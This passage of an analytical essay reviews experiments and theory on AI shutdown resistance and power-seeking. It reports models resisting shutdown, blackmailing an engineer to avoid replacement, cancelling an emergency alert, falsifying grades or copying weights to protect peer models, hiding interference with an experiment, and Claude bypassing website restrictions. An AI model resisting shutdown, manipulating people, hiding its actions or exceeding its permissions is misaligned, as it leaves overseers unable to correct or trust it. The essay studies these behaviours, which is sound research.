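We can use these versions to test two guesses about what Gemini was protecting. If it was protecting its task, it should resist a shutdown that would prevent it from submitting answers, but accept one that comes afterward. If it was protecting its own operation, it should resist both. Gemini accepted every shutdown that came after the task was done, which clearly favors the first guess. If it was protecting its operation, the threat of being wiped should also have made it resist more, but it didn't resist at all.

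The model's written reasoning supports the same conclusion. Whenever it had advance warning but failed to comply, it wrote that it had to finish its task or at least avoid losing its progress.

These results still allow for a weak preference for staying in operation. In every version with full compliance, the model had an instruction to shut down, and a strong tendency to follow instructions could outweigh that preference. A better test would leave out the instruction and let the model choose between two equally good ways to finish its work, one of which would turn it off afterward. If the model avoided that option much more than half the time, regardless of the order in which the options appeared, we would have some evidence that it protects its operation for its own sake.

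Full compliance in 1,000 runs also doesn't prove that the rate of resistance is zero. If the true rate were 0.3 percent, the chance of seeing no resistance in 1,000 runs would be 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 5 percent. So the result makes rates above roughly 0.3 percent unlikely for this prompt and environment.

A harder problem is that we don't know whether the model believed the threat or, in Powers's terms, whether the disturbance reached the sensor. In the original version, Gemini raised the possibility that the shutdown was part of the real challenge in 33 percent of the noncompliant runs. When the team warned it in advance, this rose to 89 percent, but there were far fewer noncompliant runs, so the share of all runs fell from about 31 percent to about 14 percent. Some of what looks like resistance may have been an attempt to solve a puzzle. A model that thinks the shutdown is pretend also has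 little to resist, so its compliance is weak evidence about how it would treat a real one.

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) reports results from a larger experiment of the same kind, in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues tested thirteen models. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted shutdown in 88 to 95 percent of runs. An instruction to allow the shutdown lowered the rate to 2 percent for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4. When the prompt made clear that Grok 4 should shut down even if that interfered with its task, it still resisted in 67 percent of runs. The rate fell to 2 percent only when the prompt put shutdown above any other instruction.

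Thorstad gives four reasons not to infer much from this about catastrophic risk. The task involved no serious harm, the evidence came from one study of one task, most of the resistance came from one model, and the DeepMind team eliminated the behavior in three models by clarifying the instructions. The last reason doesn't apply to Grok 4, which wasn't one of the three. Still, both studies found that resistance depends heavily on wording, which is hard to explain if the models have a strong and general drive to keep running.

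### Whether instructions can limit a goal

Readers of the DeepMind team's report disagreed about whether its explanation was reassuring. One critic argued that a model that prevents its own shutdown to finish a task is already doing what people fear, because it has worked out that staying on is useful for its goal. Staying on is useful for almost any goal, so this behavior doesn't require a lasting goal of survival. The model could reach the same conclusion again in every session, with a different goal each time.

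The critic thought the instructions worked because explicit orders influence current models more than the advantages of staying on do. A programmer can add a rule about shutdown, but that rule won't cover the next unwanted behavior that is useful to an agent. The critic also expected such reasoning to grow stronger as developers train models on longer tasks.

A member of the team replied that a model may resist shutdown for either of two reasons. Someone may have given it a task that the shutdown would interrupt, or training may have given it a tendency to preserve itself whatever its task. The experiments fit the first explanation well enough that they give little evidence for the second. The difference matters for safety because people who can set a goal in plain language can also set limits on it and state that the limits come first. The team member considered both kinds of model dangerous,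 but saw a model that adopts whatever goal it receives as a powerful tool and a model with a goal of its own as an agent.

The two sides largely agreed about what the models had done, but disagreed about how much instructions can change that behavior. Experiments could partly settle this. One participant predicted that the models would still resist shutdown if the prompt said only that their real goal is to do what the user intends, without mentioning shutdown. The team member agreed, arguing that the user's intent is unclear in such a strange situation, so a model may treat getting around the shutdown as the test.

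That concession seems important, because a rule that works only when it names the problem protects us only from the problems we have thought of. But if the critic is right, models will find many other unwanted means, and an experiment about one shutdown notice can't show how often they do. The results are evidence against survival as a goal in itself, but not against its usefulness as a means.

### Blackmail without a competing task

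Other experiments seem to show protection that the assigned task can't explain. In Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), models with harmless business goals worked for fictional companies, where they could send emails and access sensitive information. The researchers then either threatened to replace the model with an updated version or changed the company's direction to conflict with the model's goal. Willison, in *Agentic Misalignment*, says they tested 16 models and describes the original scenario, in which the model reads emails from which it can infer that an engineer is about to replace it and is having an affair.

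Many models threatened to reveal the affair. The Jerusalem Post reports a rate of up to 96 percent for Claude Opus 4, and Fortune (2025) reports 79 percent for DeepSeek-R1. Models often made the threat even when the instructions directly forbade such behavior.

The version most useful here removed the conflict of goals. The researchers gave the model no explicit goal, and the emails said its replacement would have the same priorities. A model that protects only its task should then have no reason to object, but most models still resorted to blackmail. The DeepMind team found the opposite when it removed the conflict from its own experiment.

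The models' reasoning varied, and Anthropic's researchers didn't conclude that the models simply wanted to survive. Some wrote that self-preservation was critical, but others reasoned that they had served the company well and that shutting them down must be a mistake. Some doubted the claim that the new model had the same priorities. A model with that doubt might still be protecting the company's goals as it understood them, so the claim may not have removed the goal conflict for that model.

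The researchers also had to search for this scenario. Zvi, in *Tales of Agentic Misalignment*, quotes one of them, Aengus Lynch, as saying that it took hundreds of prompt revisions to trigger blackmail in Claude. Because the scenario was selected for producing blackmail, the 96 percent rate is almost no evidence of how often blackmail would occur in ordinary use. But selection can't fully explain why the same prompts then worked on other developers' models, which surprised Lynch. A shared tendency could explain it, and so could stories in the models' training text, where an affair and a threatened character often lead to blackmail.

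In the most extreme scenario, the model could leave an executive to die by canceling an emergency alert. Anthropic called it "extremely contrived". LawAI reports that DeepSeek-R1 canceled the alert 94 percent of the time, while Claude Sonnet 3.7 always accepted being replaced. The scenario therefore didn't force every model to make the same choice.

Later work again points to the wording of the prompt. *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026) describes a March 2026 Google DeepMind study that traced much of the earlier scheming to prompts that stressed the importance of achieving the goal. Without such language, which companies hardly ever use in their own prompts, scheming and sabotage for self-preservation dropped to almost nothing. *SchemeArena* (2026) likewise found that an explicit long-term goal in the prompt was the main driver of scheming.

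These findings are hard to reconcile with Anthropic's version without a goal, where the threat of replacement was enough for most models. The experiments used different scenarios and partly different models, so we can't tell which difference matters. The obvious way to find out would be to run both groups' prompts on the same set of models.

### Protecting another model

*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, a 2026 paper by Yujin Potter, Dawn Song and colleagues, reports that agents can protect things their instructions don't tell them to protect. All eight models in the study, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, sometimes acted to keep another model from being shut down.

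In one scenario, the model grades another AI agent's work for a fictional company that shuts down any agent that scores too low. The work is poor, so an honest grade would lead to a shutdown. In another, the model moves files off a server the company is about to retire, and the rules require it to leave behind an old file containing the other agent's weights. The model has no instructions to protect the other agent, but it does have a record of 47 rounds of cooperation games with that agent, including a trust score of 9.5, 5.2 or 2.1 out of 10.

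The researchers' measure of dishonest grading follows Powers's steps closely. They first measured how often the model inflated grades when the policy didn't mention shutdown, then subtracted that rate from the rate when it did. If a model passed the failing agent in 60 of 100 runs under threat of shutdown and in 10 of 100 without it, the score would be 50 percentage points. Ordinary leniency or careless marking would raise both rates and so cancel out.

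According to Kahn, Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown of a trusted partner in 99.7 percent of runs, and Gemini 3 Pro saved a partner's weights in up to 97 percent. Claude Haiku 4.5 usually refused openly and argued that the other agent deserved an appeal. All the models gave some protection to agents with a poor record of cooperation, though less than to trusted ones.

The models also protected themselves more when they knew of another agent. Gemini 3 Pro disabled its own shutdown in 31 percent of runs with a partner and in 1 percent without one. Gemini 3 Flash reasoned that if it were gone, the other agent would be left without a partner. This suggests at least part of the self-protection was for the other agent's sake.

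Song told Kahn that the prompts did not stress the importance of the task. But the standard prompt, printed in the supplement to the team's follow-up paper, *Frontier models resist the shutdown of other models*, tells agents that they should keep working until the task is complete and that they don't need permission. This may have made them bolder. It can't easily explain why they protected the other agent, because doing the task as instructed would have led to that agent's shutdown.

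*Peer-Preservation in LLMs*, an independent replication with five of the models, confirmed that protection generally increases with trust. Its rates for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10 percentage points of the originals, but those for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20. When the original researchers ran Gemini 3 Flash again with the same setup, their results also differed from the originals, perhaps because Google had changed the model.

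The replication also replaced the AI agent with a human employee who would be fired after a low grade. Four models protected the employee about as much as they had protected the agent. Fifty runs per condition could miss a modest difference, but the result is still evidence against special loyalty among AI systems. As with Powers's statue, the first experiment seems to have disturbed something close to the controlled variable, but not the variable itself. It may be a better guess that the models avoid harming a colleague and treat a shutdown as harm.

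The models may instead have been rescuing a valuable file, whoever it belonged to. In their follow-up, Potter's team included a condition that replaces the weights with a customer database. If models rescue the database just as often, the copying is weak evidence that they protect other agents. The dishonest grades would still need an explanation, because no file is at stake there.

The sensor also mattered in the replication. The smallest model, Qwen3.5-2B, read the record of its past cooperation in only about 46 percent of runs, so in the rest it had no information about the relationship to respond to. A one-sentence reminder raised the rate to 99 percent. Larger Qwen models generally protected the other agent less, though the decline wasn't steady. More reasoning increased protection in Gemini 3 Flash and reduced it in GPT-5.2 and Kimi K2.5.

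In nearly all the cases where Kimi K2.5 protected the other agent, it recognized in its written reasoning that this conflicted with its instructions and gave a justification for going ahead, so simple confusion is an unlikely explanation for this model's behavior. This doesn't show what the model was aiming at, and both papers leave the cause open. Potter and colleagues call protection of another model an "unassigned goal". Nobody assigned it, but role-playing, or safety training that makes a model too reluctant to cause harm, could produce the same behavior.

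### Tests on newer models

Newer models do much better in the original blackmail scenarios. An independent group ran Anthropic's published code on five models from late 2025, and Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 never took the harmful action. Gemini 3 Pro took it most often, and its reasoning showed that it treated the scenarios as puzzles. Warnings and threats in the prompt made little difference, but a clear ranking of instructions reduced the harm, and a more specific ranking reduced it further. The group found that Claude usually recognized the scenario as a test, so its perfect record may overstate how well it would behave elsewhere.

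*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) notes that Anthropic has reported substantial progress on the old tests, but it describes new failures in simulations with later models. In one simulation, a research team had overruled an agent's objection to an experiment. Many models interfered with the experiment without permission. Most of them told the team what they had done, but Gemini 3.1 Pro often hid it.

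These agents seem to have been protecting a value, concern for the welfare of an AI model. They weren't defending their own operation, and their assigned task was to help with the experiment. The coding agents that drifted toward security and privacy had behaved similarly, which suggests that guesses about what an agent protects should include values from training as well as its task and its own survival.

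Lynch and colleagues warn against using their failure rates to rank models, because they searched for failures and adjusted the scenarios to particular models. A model with a low rate may be safer, or they may not have found the version of the scenario that would make it fail. They chose examples in which the model never wrote that it suspected a test, but a model can suspect one without writing it down.

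## What the argument for instrumental convergence requires

According to the argument from instrumental convergence, nearly every goal gives a capable agent reasons to keep operating and to gain power. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made the argument in 2008, and Bostrom's *The superintelligent will* (2012) gave it the form that most later writers discuss.

### The premises

We can write the argument out like this:

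1. A capable agent has final goals, which it values for their own sake, and its intelligence tells us little about what they are.
2. For a wide range of final goals and situations, the same few means raise the chance of success. Bostrom's list includes survival, resources, better technology and greater intelligence.
3. The agent can work out that these means would help.
4. It chooses actions for their expected effect on its goals, and the benefit of these means outweighs their cost.
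5. So capable agents with very different goals will tend to pursue the same means.

Bostrom calls the first premise the orthogonality thesis. He infers directly from the usefulness of the means that intelligent agents will probably pursue them. The third and fourth premises supply the steps he leaves out.

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow shows why that gap matters. A billion dollars would help Gallow achieve many things, but Gallow isn't trying to become a billionaire, because the attempt would take too much time and might well fail. Similarly, an agent that wants only to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible would delay the delivery by stopping to gather resources. We can't reply that a superintelligent agent would sacrifice very little by gathering them, because what counts as a sacrifice depends on what the agent wants, and the first premise rules out assuming that we know this.

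### What kind of agent the argument needs

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has set out in detail what an AI would have to be like for this reasoning to apply to it.

The AI must be able to search through possible plans and choose among them by some criterion. Planning must also drive its actions, since a language model might write a good plan on request and still act from habit. It must stick to its plan long enough to carry it out. Its search must also include plans for gaining power, so it has to understand its situation well enough to see that such plans exist and how they would help.

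The agent must also care, at least a little, about outcomes in the world, and far enough into the future, because gaining and using power both take time. An agent that has ten minutes to finish a coding task may not have time to break into other computers, however useful they would be.

Finally, seeking power must be the agent's best option overall. Suppose a coding agent values its ordinary work at 80. Breaking into a data center would be worth 100 if it succeeded and 0 if it failed, so the break-in is the better option only if its probability of success is above 0.8. If the agent also has an aversion to breaking in that subtracts 15 whether or not the attempt succeeds, the probability must be above 0.95. If the aversion subtracts 25, ordinary work is the better option even if the break-in is certain to succeed.

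Carlsmith thinks that older discussions passed over this comparison because they imagined an AI that could take over the world easily and in many ways. Such an AI would hardly need to consider failure, and it could probably find a route that avoided whatever it disliked doing, so even a slight advantage from holding power would be enough to favor taking over. If an AI has a real chance of failing, we have to make the comparison.

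### Counting reward functions

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, looked for a mathematical version of the argument. They considered agents that always act optimally in a world with a finite number of states. They represented an agent's goal as a reward function, which assigns a number to each state, and asked which actions are optimal for most reward functions.

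Suppose a programmer asks the coding agent to stop. If it shuts down, the project stays as it is. If it stays on, it can either repair a feature or delete it. We draw a reward for each of these three outcomes independently from the same continuous distribution, so each is equally likely to have the highest reward. Staying on is best for two thirds of reward functions because it allows two of the three outcomes.

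We can see the same thing by assigning the rewards 10, 5 and 0 in every possible order:

| Shut down | Repair the feature | Delete the feature | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Shut down |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Shut down |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Stay on |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Stay on |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Stay on |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Stay on |

If an agent can choose among n outcomes by staying on, then staying on is best for n/(n + 1) of reward functions. With 99 outcomes, that is 99 percent.

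Turner and colleagues similarly define power as the average reward an agent could obtain from a given position across many reward functions. If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the agent can expect 1/2 from the single outcome of shutdown. If it stays on and can choose between two outcomes, it can expect 2/3, and so has more power.

The word "most" has a special meaning in their theorems. They take a reward function, list every way of reassigning its rewards among the states, and count each version equally. They don't claim that developers are equally likely to produce each version. They acknowledge that developers usually try to specify a good reward function, but suspect that even careful developers may find it hard to avoid reward functions that favor harmful power-seeking.

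The count stops mattering once we know an agent's goal. An agent with the rewards 10, 5 and 0 from the top row will shut down every time, and the other five rows have no effect on it. If we know only how training tends to turn out, we should use those odds instead of the count. For example, if training makes stopping on request the best outcome for 95 agents in 100, then 5 in 100 will prefer to stay on, regardless of the count in the table.

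The result also depends on how we divide up the outcomes. If the agent always values repairing and deleting the feature equally, those two outcomes act as one, and staying on is best only half the time. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, bases an objection on this by replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave. By the same theorem, most reward functions favor entering Dreamland if it is large enough. That would imply we could make AI safe by telling it about Dreamland. If we reply that a sensible agent would see all these states as much the same, we can no longer predict what agents will do by counting states.

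The reply seems right to me about the sheep, and it weakens the theorem, because a figure like 99 percent partly reflects how finely somebody chose to describe the world. But repairing a feature and deleting it are different, and a programmer who wants one usually doesn't want the other, while shutdown prevents both however we describe the states.

### Goals that a sentence can change

Real agents don't act optimally. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, replaced optimality with a weaker condition called retargetability. A decision procedure is retargetable if changing some parameter, such as its reward function, makes it bring about a different kind of outcome.

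More exactly, suppose each parameter setting that makes shutdown more likely than staying on has n rearrangements that make staying on more likely, and we never get the same rearranged setting twice. Then at least n times as many settings favor staying on as favor shutdown. In the table above, n is 2, because we can swap the reward for shutdown with either of the other two.

Very different procedures meet this condition. One picks the outcome with the highest reward. Another ignores the rewards and picks a final outcome at random, so it stays on two times out of three. A third takes a number from 1 to 6 and shuts down only if the number is 1. A procedure that always shuts down is not retargetable, because no setting changes what it does.

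The random procedure is retargetable but has no goal, so retargetability can't be a test for having one. Retargetability does require some competence, though. Turner and Tadepalli point out that driving to a randomly chosen destination is very different from turning the steering wheel at random.

Turner and Tadepalli illustrate this with *Montezuma's Revenge*, a video game set in a temple full of traps. DQN, an early learning algorithm, never gets out of the first room, so no change to its rewards can send it anywhere else. An algorithm that explores better can learn to reach a sword several rooms away, and will go there if the sword earns more reward than a nearby key. They speculate that better training methods are generally more retargetable. If so, the agents those methods produce will more often seek power.

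Their examples mostly concern training, where the parameter is a reward function. In an agent scaffold, the parameter can be a sentence. A model with fixed weights will repair a feature or delete it, depending on what the programmer writes, so a scaffold is highly retargetable for ordinary tasks. It may become less retargetable during a run, since some models in the goal-reversal test kept to their old goal.

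The worrying conclusion also requires that some change of instruction take the agent from accepting a shutdown to preventing one. A model may be retargetable in every other respect and still accept every shutdown, whatever its task, like the procedure that always shuts down. The shutdown experiments suggest that some models aren't like this, since their compliance depended on the wording of the prompt. But this sensitivity also lets the programmer use the prompt to give shutdown priority.

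An adjustable thermostat is also retargetable, since turning the dial changes the temperature it maintains. But no dial setting makes it stop someone from unplugging it, because all it can do is turn a furnace on and off. DQN was similarly limited, since no reward could get it out of the first room.

The argument also depends on whether the parameter selects actions or outcomes. Suppose the character in the game will die unless it climbs down a ladder, and there are five possible moves. If the parameter selects a move, most settings will select one of the other four, and the character will die. If the parameter selects a final outcome, most settings will send the character down the ladder, because most outcomes require it to be alive. A script with an editable list of commands is like a parameter that selects moves. A scaffold that receives a description of a result and finds its own commands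 is much closer to one that selects outcomes. Turner and Tadepalli consider retargetability over actions less concerning, but also less useful.

### More likely is not the same as likely

Gallow tests the argument on Sia, an imaginary superintelligent agent whose desires we draw at random. In a single choice between two acts, Sia is equally likely to prefer either one. With more acts, or a series of choices, Gallow finds that Sia is biased toward acts that leave less to chance, toward keeping its present desires, and toward choices that lead to more choices later. Gallow finds no general bias toward survival, resources, technology or greater intelligence.

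The bias against chance comes from averaging. An act with a certain outcome might lead to exactly what Sia wants most. An act that could lead to any of a hundred outcomes will usually have a middling expected value, because good and bad outcomes cancel out, so the certain act is more often the best one available (and more often the worst). The effect can be small. In one of Gallow's illustrations, Sia chooses among three acts with probabilities of 38, 33 and 29 percent.

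To show the bias toward later choices, Gallow imagines offering Sia one prize a day. Sia can take it, which ends the game, or wait for the next. With five prizes, each equally likely to be Sia's favorite, Sia will wait on the first day 80 percent of the time. In the coding agent example, staying on is a small version of waiting, so Gallow and Turner agree on this point.

But a bias toward later choices can lead Sia to risk its survival. Suppose Sia can either take a safe option that ends the game or play a round of Russian roulette, and gets the same choice again if it survives. If Sia chooses among complete plans in advance, only one of them takes the safe option immediately, while many begin with a round of roulette. Random desires then make Sia more likely to play, even though each round has a one-in-six chance of killing it.

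Gallow adds that a choice can be more likely than its alternatives and still be unlikely. People asked for a number between one and a billion are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they probably won't say either. This is a good objection to Bostrom's claim that catastrophe is the default outcome of creating a superintelligence. But the risk could still be large, because Gallow also proves that with n available acts, Sia has at least a 1/2ⁿ⁻¹ chance of choosing any particular one, provided its desires can distinguish between the acts themselves. If one of three available acts disempowers humanity, that chance is at least 25 percent. This danger comes from giving a powerful agent random desires and would exist without any convergence.

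### When we can rank options by power

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) defends a limited version of the convergence thesis. He measures an agent's power by the range of *lotteries* it can choose from, where a lottery assigns a probability to each possible outcome. If one option offers every lottery that another does and more, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose the first option. If that option extends the range in every direction, as a large supply of money or computing power might, the agent is almost certain to choose it and will accept some risk to get it.

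Survival usually increases an agent's power on this definition. An agent that stays on can generally produce whatever would have happened without it, by doing nothing, and it can do other things as well.

Most real choices open some possibilities and close others. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. One option, the shield, lets an agent rule out any one of them and makes the other three equally likely. The other option, the boost, lets it raise one outcome to a probability of 1/2 and leaves the others at 1/6 each. Which option an agent prefers depends on how many of the outcomes it would be happy with:

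| Agent's goal | Expected value of the shield | Expected value of the boost |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid one bad outcome (worth 0; the others are worth 1) | 1 | 5/6 |
| Get one good outcome (worth 1; the others are worth 0) | 1/3 | 1/2 |

Neither option gives an agent more power in a sense that would let us predict its choice without knowing its goals. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of options by power can support such a prediction. We have to know something about the agent's goals, or at least about the process that produced them.

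The exception is an agent that could get nearly absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome. An agent with almost any goal would want such power, unless getting it required large sacrifices or the agent already expected to do very well without it. So the convergence thesis is most predictive for an AI that could defeat everyone else, and much less predictive for one among many agents and institutions that can resist it. Tarsney also notes that even a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power would be ample reason to worry.

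### How much power the risk argument needs

Thorstad separates three claims that people often treat as one. The weakest is that power would help an agent achieve many different goals. A stronger claim is that agents will pursue power. The argument for catastrophe needs the strongest claim, that agents will pursue power to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity.

Nearly everyone wants money, but few people would rob a bank to get it, even if they thought they could get away with it. Hardly anyone wants to rule the world. Most people have other values that limit what they will do for power, and an AI could have such values too.

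Power in Turner's sense also differs from power over people. An agent that wants to save the whales would like to be in a better position to save them, and that needn't harm anyone. In Tarsney's example, friends ordering a pizza are all so polite that they would accept anyone's suggestion, so each has absolute power over the toppings. But when people and agents want incompatible things and neither will give way, one side's power partly reduces the other's.

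Thorstad's other objection is that the theorems count goals an agent was never likely to have. Suppose Thorstad can help an old lady across the street, which he values at 1, or rob her, which he values at −100. Swapping the two numbers gives the values of a robber, but this doesn't show that he nearly became one. Adding blackmail and murder to his options creates many more ways to rearrange his values, but makes him no more likely to commit a crime.

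This seems decisive against inferring a probability of catastrophe from the theorems. It doesn't show that the probability is low, because that depends on which goals training produces. Thorstad is optimistic about this, partly because language models understand moral reasons. When he asked GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligence whose only goal was to cure cancer quickly, it refused to give people tumors for research. This is weak evidence, because a model's answer to a moral question may not predict what it will do. In Anthropic's experiments, models resorted to blackmail even when their instructions forbade it.

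### Dangerous ways to reach a known goal

Programmers usually know what they have told a coding agent to do, but even an agent with a known goal can choose a dangerous way to reach it.

Suppose 1,000 plans would accomplish some very difficult task, and 990 of them would harm people. Most successful plans for this one goal are then harmful, whereas instrumental convergence is the claim that many different goals favor similar means. Learning the agent's goal would remove our uncertainty about what it is trying to achieve, but we still wouldn't know which plan it would choose.

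We can't predict what the agent will do from the number of harmful plans alone. An agent that picks at random among the successful plans will pick a harmful one 99 percent of the time, while an agent that reliably rejects harmful plans will look for one of the ten harmless plans and may fail more often as a result. The task determines how much success an agent must give up to be safe, but whether the agent gives it up depends on how it chooses. Attempting the task is itself dangerous only if every successful plan is harmful.

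The trial-and-error search that usually ended by weakening its check was a small case of picking at random among successful plans.

### Which criteria supply the premises

To use either argument about a coding agent, we need to know whether it chooses actions because of consequences it foresees. Most of the criteria in the earlier sections don't establish this:

| Criterion | What it tells us | What it leaves open |
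|---|---|---|
| Error correction | The agent reduces a measured error | Whether it chooses between different means |
| Equifinality | Blocking one route won't prevent the result | Whether it found the other routes by looking ahead |
| Ultrastability | It replaces a method that has failed | Whether it can judge a method before trying it |
| Stability of the goal | It could pursue one end for a long time | Whether it makes long plans |
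| Prediction from a goal | The goal accounts for its past choices | Whether it plans or follows a table of responses |

An agent needs foresight to avoid its first shutdown on purpose. An ultrastable system changes its behavior after something goes wrong. Ashby's kitten, for example, can learn from a painful fire because it survives, but an agent that someone has switched off can't try a different approach.

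There is a way around this if something outside the agent survives. A retry loop can start a new run with a record of how the last one ended. Training can compare thousands of runs and reinforce whatever the successful ones did. If the runs that avoided interruption succeeded more often, the model could acquire a habit of avoiding interruption without any reasoning about why it helps. That habit might be as unwelcome as deliberate resistance, but we could expect it to fail if the off switch looked different. An agent that understood the consequences could recognize the new switch.

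Kenton and colleagues' test, which checks whether an agent acts differently when its actions have different effects, comes closer to what we need.

We could adapt this test to the means on Bostrom's list. Suppose a coding agent learns that its computer will shut down in an hour, and finds a form for reserving more time. Its instructions don't mention the form. In some runs the remaining work takes ten minutes, and in others three hours. The agent is probably acting on a forecast if it reserves time only when the work would otherwise be cut short, but if it reserves time in every run, it may just have a habit of filling in forms.

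We could run the same test with unrelated tasks, such as translating a manual or planning a trip, to see whether different goals lead to the same means. We could then let the agent take the extra time from a colleague's job and see how much harm it would accept. The result would be evidence on Thorstad's question of degree, which we can't answer with a test where the reservation is free and permitted.

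The abilities needn't all belong to the same part of the system. A retry loop may supply the persistence while the model supplies the foresight. Tarsney observes that language models aren't particularly agentic on their own but can be part of a larger system that is. Carlsmith applies his conditions to an agent as a whole, even when its parts are separate AI systems.

### Training for long tasks

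One could reply that it hardly matters which criteria current agents meet, because developers are deliberately building agents that plan. Carlsmith argues that an AI able to complete a week-long coding project or run a company would need to make plans, act on them, stick to them and care about the results. The general knowledge that makes it good at such work would also help it see how power could be useful.

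This is convincing for planning and persistence. An agent that lost its plan every hour would rarely finish a week's work, so training on long tasks should favor agents that keep to their plans.

The argument is weaker for goals that reach far into the future. Carlsmith sees no strong commercial reason to build an AI that cares about the indefinite future. Many useful tasks are short, though some, such as helping a company grow over five years, are longer. Training might also produce longer-term concerns than anyone intended. For instance, a model trained to be harmless might come to care about preventing harm centuries from now.

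A long project also doesn't require every agent in it to have a long horizon. In the overnight session on the phone app, most of the long-range planning was the manager's job, so a programmer would most need to limit the manager's access to money, computers and the retry loop.

Knowing that an agent was trained on long tasks helps us least in judging whether seeking power would be its best option. If extra computing power helps an agent succeed in training and nothing discourages it from taking more than its share, training will favor agents that take it. If training also includes requests to stop and rewards agents for complying, it will instead favor agents that stop when asked. Carlsmith considers it much less certain that seeking power would be the best option than that the other conditions hold, even for superintelligent agents. He also points out that people can influence this condition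 in two ways, just as societies limit crime both by making it difficult and by teaching children that it is wrong.

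## When a stable system resists correction

Suppose the programmer decides to drop a feature while the coding agent is repairing it. A correction like this can affect a feedback system in four ways. It can change the reference value, and the system then works toward the new one. It can disturb the controlled variable without changing the reference value, and the system then counteracts the disturbance. It can stop the whole process from outside. Or it can stop one part of the system, which another part then restarts.

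Pushing back and restarting both look like resistance, and both occur in systems that have no goal of survival.

### Turning the dial or opening a window

A householder who finds the room too warm can turn the dial down or open a window. The heater in the earlier example has a gain of 9, so turning its dial down five degrees cools the room by 4.5 degrees. Opening a window that would cool an unheated room by five degrees cools this one by only half a degree, because the heater makes up the rest. The householder wants the same thing both times, but only the dial changes the heater's target temperature.

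For the coding agent, rewriting the instruction is like turning the dial. But suppose the programmer leaves the instruction alone and deletes the feature's files by hand. The next test report shows new failures, so the agent restores the files from the project's version history, and it does so again each time the programmer deletes them. The test report looks the same whether the deletion was a correction or a colleague's accident, so a more capable agent undoes either one faster.

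We can check this explanation by changing the instruction. If the agent then deletes the files itself, it had been restoring them for the sake of the task. If it keeps restoring them, we need another explanation.

A correction can also reach one part of a system and miss another. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) treats the ability to change goals at every level as crucial to control, and gives the example of a tourist who meets heavy traffic on the way to the airport and can change the route, the flight or the whole trip. In a system of agents, each level may have its own feedback loop. If the programmer tells one worker agent to drop the feature, the worker may comply. But if the feature is still on a manager agent's list, the manager will find it unfinished and assign another worker. The correction resets the worker's reference value, but the manager's loop counteracts it as a disturbance.

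### Stopping the process, and starting it again

A thermostat does nothing to stop someone from unplugging it. It can't detect what the person is about to do, and once unplugged it has no power. A coding agent is in much the same position if the programmer ends its process without warning, because the model keeps nothing between calls and no program is left to call it.

An agent can therefore resist a stop from outside only by acting before it happens. The agent must foresee the stop, work out that it would interfere with something the agent is pursuing, and have some way to prevent it. The shutdown experiments gave agents both a warning and a way to prevent the shutdown. Giving shutdown priority over the task in the prompt removed nearly all the resistance, in effect by making stopping part of what the agent was supposed to do.

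A retry loop can restart an agent without this foresight. The programmer stops the agent, and the loop finds that the tests still fail and runs the agent again. If the loop has a budget of ten runs, the programmer may have to stop the agent ten times. The loop treats the stop like a crash unless its code distinguishes the two. Even the careful loop design from the first section has no separate end state for work that a person has canceled. Adding a "canceled" state would fix this, provided the loop checks it before every run and the agent can't edit it.

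### Restrictions that Claude worked around

Some recent failures on real websites look like compensation for a disturbance. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts them into four groups. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form it should not have, reached data that required a token or fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits in its web-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal and the behavior much less severe than the cybersecurity incidents it had reported in July and September.

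According to a Korean summary of the report, *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), the cases described in detail arose during ordinary work such as searching the web, analyzing scientific data and filling in forms. Anthropic calls most of them "persistence", meaning that when Claude couldn't finish a task as given, it worked around the restriction instead of stopping.

The philosophers' definition of persistence fits these cases well. A website's owner had decided what visitors may do, but the agent encountered that decision as a failed request. Its task stayed the same, and it found another route. Nobody in these cases was trying to switch Claude off, so they are little evidence of whether it would protect its own operation. The form is a less clear case because it accepted anyone's entry, so the agent seems to have crossed a limit without meeting an obstacle.

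Habit could explain much of this behavior. Developers train agents to recover from errors, and a deliberate refusal can produce an error message similar to that of a broken link. An agent with a lot of practice at getting past faults may treat a rule the same way.

Anthropic thinks that clearer statements of the target, the permitted actions and the network limits might have prevented some of the failures. An instruction such as "use only the free public pages" would put the restriction into the feedback loop's reference value. But people give agents ambiguous tasks every day, so Anthropic also relies on alignment training and on classifiers, programs that screen what a model does. Southern (2026), in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, reports that the company has also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. This measure works whether the behavior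 came from a habit or a goal.

### Reasons to keep a goal

An agent that understands a correction might resist it deliberately. Suppose an agent aims only to make tests pass and expects to repair 100 tests this month. It then learns that the programmer will give it a different goal tomorrow, and that it would repair only 5 tests as a result. The change would mean 95 fewer repairs, so the agent's present goal gives it a reason to prevent the change by any means that would lose fewer repairs than that.

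Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) point out in *Corrigibility* that this reasoning still works if the agent knows that its programmers meant to give it another goal. The agent would still judge the correction by the goal it was mistakenly given. Gallow's finding of a bias toward keeping present desires suggests the same conclusion.

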